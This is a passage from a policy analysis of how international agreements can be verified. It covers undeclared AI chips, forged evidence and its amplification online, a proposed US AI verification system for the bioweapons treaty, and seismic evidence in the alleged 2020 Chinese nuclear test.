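| Declared sites and chip counts | Where declared chips are | Members that trust the inspectors | Locations and numbers | Could start now | Syria's declaration, which inspectors could test |
| Committed record | That nobody changed the files later | Anyone who holds the fingerprint | Almost nothing until a check | Research stage | Chain of custody |
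| Repeating a sample of the work | That the declared work took place | Governments that trust the facility | Selected files, to the facility | Needs a data centre both sides trust | A second laboratory |
| Jointly checked equipment | That the fingerprints cover all traffic | Both disputants | Fingerprints only | Design stage | Video of sampling, which Russia requested |
| Inspections | What is in the building | Members that trust the inspectors | Layout and equipment | Ready, but slow and labour-intensive | The OPCW team at Navalny's bedside |
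| Protected informants | Where to look | Inspectors | The informant's name, to a few people | Ready, with uncertain results | Anonymous witnesses from Douma |

### Chips that nobody declared

Most of these tools work only on sites that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, five protect whistleblowers and three would repeat declared work. The proposals pay less attention to finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this task to become impossible first, as developers learn to build dangerous systems with less computing power.

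Many AI chips are already hard to locate, according to figures from Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch identified the sites of about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it was looking only for large, visible data centres. It could trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, but hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 powerful chips, but may miss smaller ones.

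Even if members tracked every new chip from the factory, they would still have to find the chips sold before the agreement began. A government could hide a few thousand of those and still pass every check on its declared sites.

### Forgeries and false confirmation

When inspectors cannot get in, outsiders often rely on open-source investigation, piecing together events from public photographs, videos, documents and satellite images. *Turning OSINV inside the machine*, an article in a Harvard journal, describes how major newsrooms have adopted the method. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions* warns that AI is making fakes easier to produce and harder to detect.

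A forged picture can do more damage once other people repeat it. In *Evidence Poisoning*, Dekens describes how this can happen. Somebody shares a fake screenshot, people discuss it on a forum, and a low-quality website publishes an article about the discussion. An AI search tool then reports that "several online sources" support the claim, and an analyst quotes the tool. Dekens also warns about invented witnesses with years of AI-written posts, and about real footage labeled with a false date or place.

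Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a charge is true, then sees five posts supporting it, each twice as likely to appear if the charge is true. If the posts are independent, they multiply the odds by 32 and should raise the observer's belief to 93%. If all five came from one screenshot, they multiply the odds by only 2 and should raise it to 46%. A forger therefore gains more by making copies look independent than by improving the original.

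Forgery also makes it easier to deny real evidence. Russia has already called the Telegram post in Ukraine's tear gas report a fabrication, and any accused government can now say a photograph came from an AI model. Fingerprints can help here too. The OPCW could not verify the date of a soldier's photograph of a gas grenade at Mariivka. If his phone had sent the picture's fingerprint to a neutral archive the day he took it, the archive could have shown the picture was at least that old. It could not have shown that the scene was genuine, since someone can stage or forge a picture before sending its fingerprint.

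An innocent government could also use committed records to defend itself. If a forged training log appeared online, the operator could let inspectors compare it with the files that match the fingerprints from the same days. But a careful forger would attribute the log to an undeclared site, which would have no committed records to compare.

### President Trump's AI verification system

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised specialists because Washington had resisted BWC verification since 2001. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of his 58-minute speech on the subject, and that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan.

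American officials offered some detail at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments complete their yearly declarations, flag worrying research and investigate who was behind an attack. He mentioned verification again only in his last paragraph, and did not connect it to AI. The speakers avoided a question about how anyone could show that such a system worked. The United States had not submitted a working paper on the idea to the BWC working group that month.

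Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, was more hopeful about the politics than about the technology. He found both sceptics and enthusiasts among specialists, but none who thought AI alone could fill the gap in the treaty. He still urged BWC members to use the American interest before it faded, especially as Russia had called the proposal "brilliant". By August 2026 American delegates were questioning wording on legally binding verification, so members seem to have gained little from that interest.

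The BWC mainly lacks access and reliable data, which better analysis cannot replace. An AI system could compare thousands of declarations and scientific papers and detect that an institute had bought more fermenters than its research needed, but it could not detect an undeclared freezer there. An accused government would also ask who had trained the system, as Russia asked who had invited the OPCW's inspectors. Members could partly answer that with a blind test. Scientists from India or Brazil would write fictional declarations, hide violations in some of them and publish how many the system found.

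For AI agreements, Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system could evaluate a rival's secret model and report the result without revealing the model. This would be very useful, but they say it depends on favourable developments in AI, and both governments would have to trust the system.

### A shared sensor network and an alleged nuclear test

In Geneva again on 6 February 2026, DiNanno accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. He said that China had used decoupling, setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. China called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for new American tests, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026).

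Unlike the chemical and biological cases, this dispute began with recordings that an international body had made at the time. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors, with 307 of 337 planned stations certified. It first said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear explosion on that date. China's ambassador in Vienna cited this statement against the American charge (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

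The CTBTO (2026) added on 17 February that its network had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were "far below that level", so the data alone could not show what had caused them. China had therefore treated the lack of a detection as stronger evidence than it was.

The United States overstated its evidence too. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* reports that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, saw "very little possibility" that a magnitude 2.75 seismic signal was anything other than an explosion. A station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from the Lop Nur test site, recorded the signal. The Norwegian monitoring organisation NORSAR agreed that the wave pattern could fit an explosion. But a small earthquake can look the same when only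 one station has a good recording, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

Decoupling also makes the size of any explosion uncertain. NORSAR's head of seismology thought that, without decoupling, an explosion of that magnitude would equal perhaps tens of tonnes of TNT. If the signal looked like 20 tonnes, but a cavity in rock had muffled it by a factor of 20 to 40, the range Liang gives, the explosion would have been 400 to 800 tonnes. In salt the factor could reach 70, which would make it 1,400 tonnes. Liang notes that China's earlier tests at Lop Nur were in granite or other rock, but Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the site's salt geology suitable for decoupling. They compared satellite images of one tunnel area from March and June 2020 and saw no significant change, which neither supports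 nor disproves the charge.

Because the recordings still existed, specialists could also reanalyse them with better methods. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform crosscorrelation*, Kitov (2026) searched three days of data for signals resembling earlier events in the region. The CTBTO's routine bulletin listed one event, but he found 30 candidates, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred during working hours, which suggests mining and other industry. The candidates still need an analyst's review, and he did not identify any as a nuclear test. His result suggests that routine processing misses many small events.

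The same kind of monitoring gave a much clearer result in 1997, when American officials suspected a Russian test near the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. In about an hour, a prototype of the international data centre automatically located the event under the sea, tens of kilometres from land, where a secret nuclear test was not credible. Richards and Kim (1997) used a station outside the treaty network to confirm that the waves looked like an earthquake's. American officials still called the event "unresolved" more than a month later. That November the CIA said the event was almost certainly not nuclear, but maintained that seismic data could not distinguish an explosion from an earthquake with certainty.

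An inspection of the Chinese site might settle what the sensor data cannot, but the test-ban treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that the nuclear powers visit each other's test sites and agree on what counts as a test, which the treaty does not define. Meanwhile, the United States is trying to improve its sensors. On 30 September 2026, it set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to study how to detect decoupled explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

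An AI monitoring network would also have a threshold below which it could not identify violations, and its operators should publish that threshold in advance. The test-ban network has collected data for decades, but the right to inspect has never taken effect. Negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid this gap by starting inspections and monitoring on the same day.
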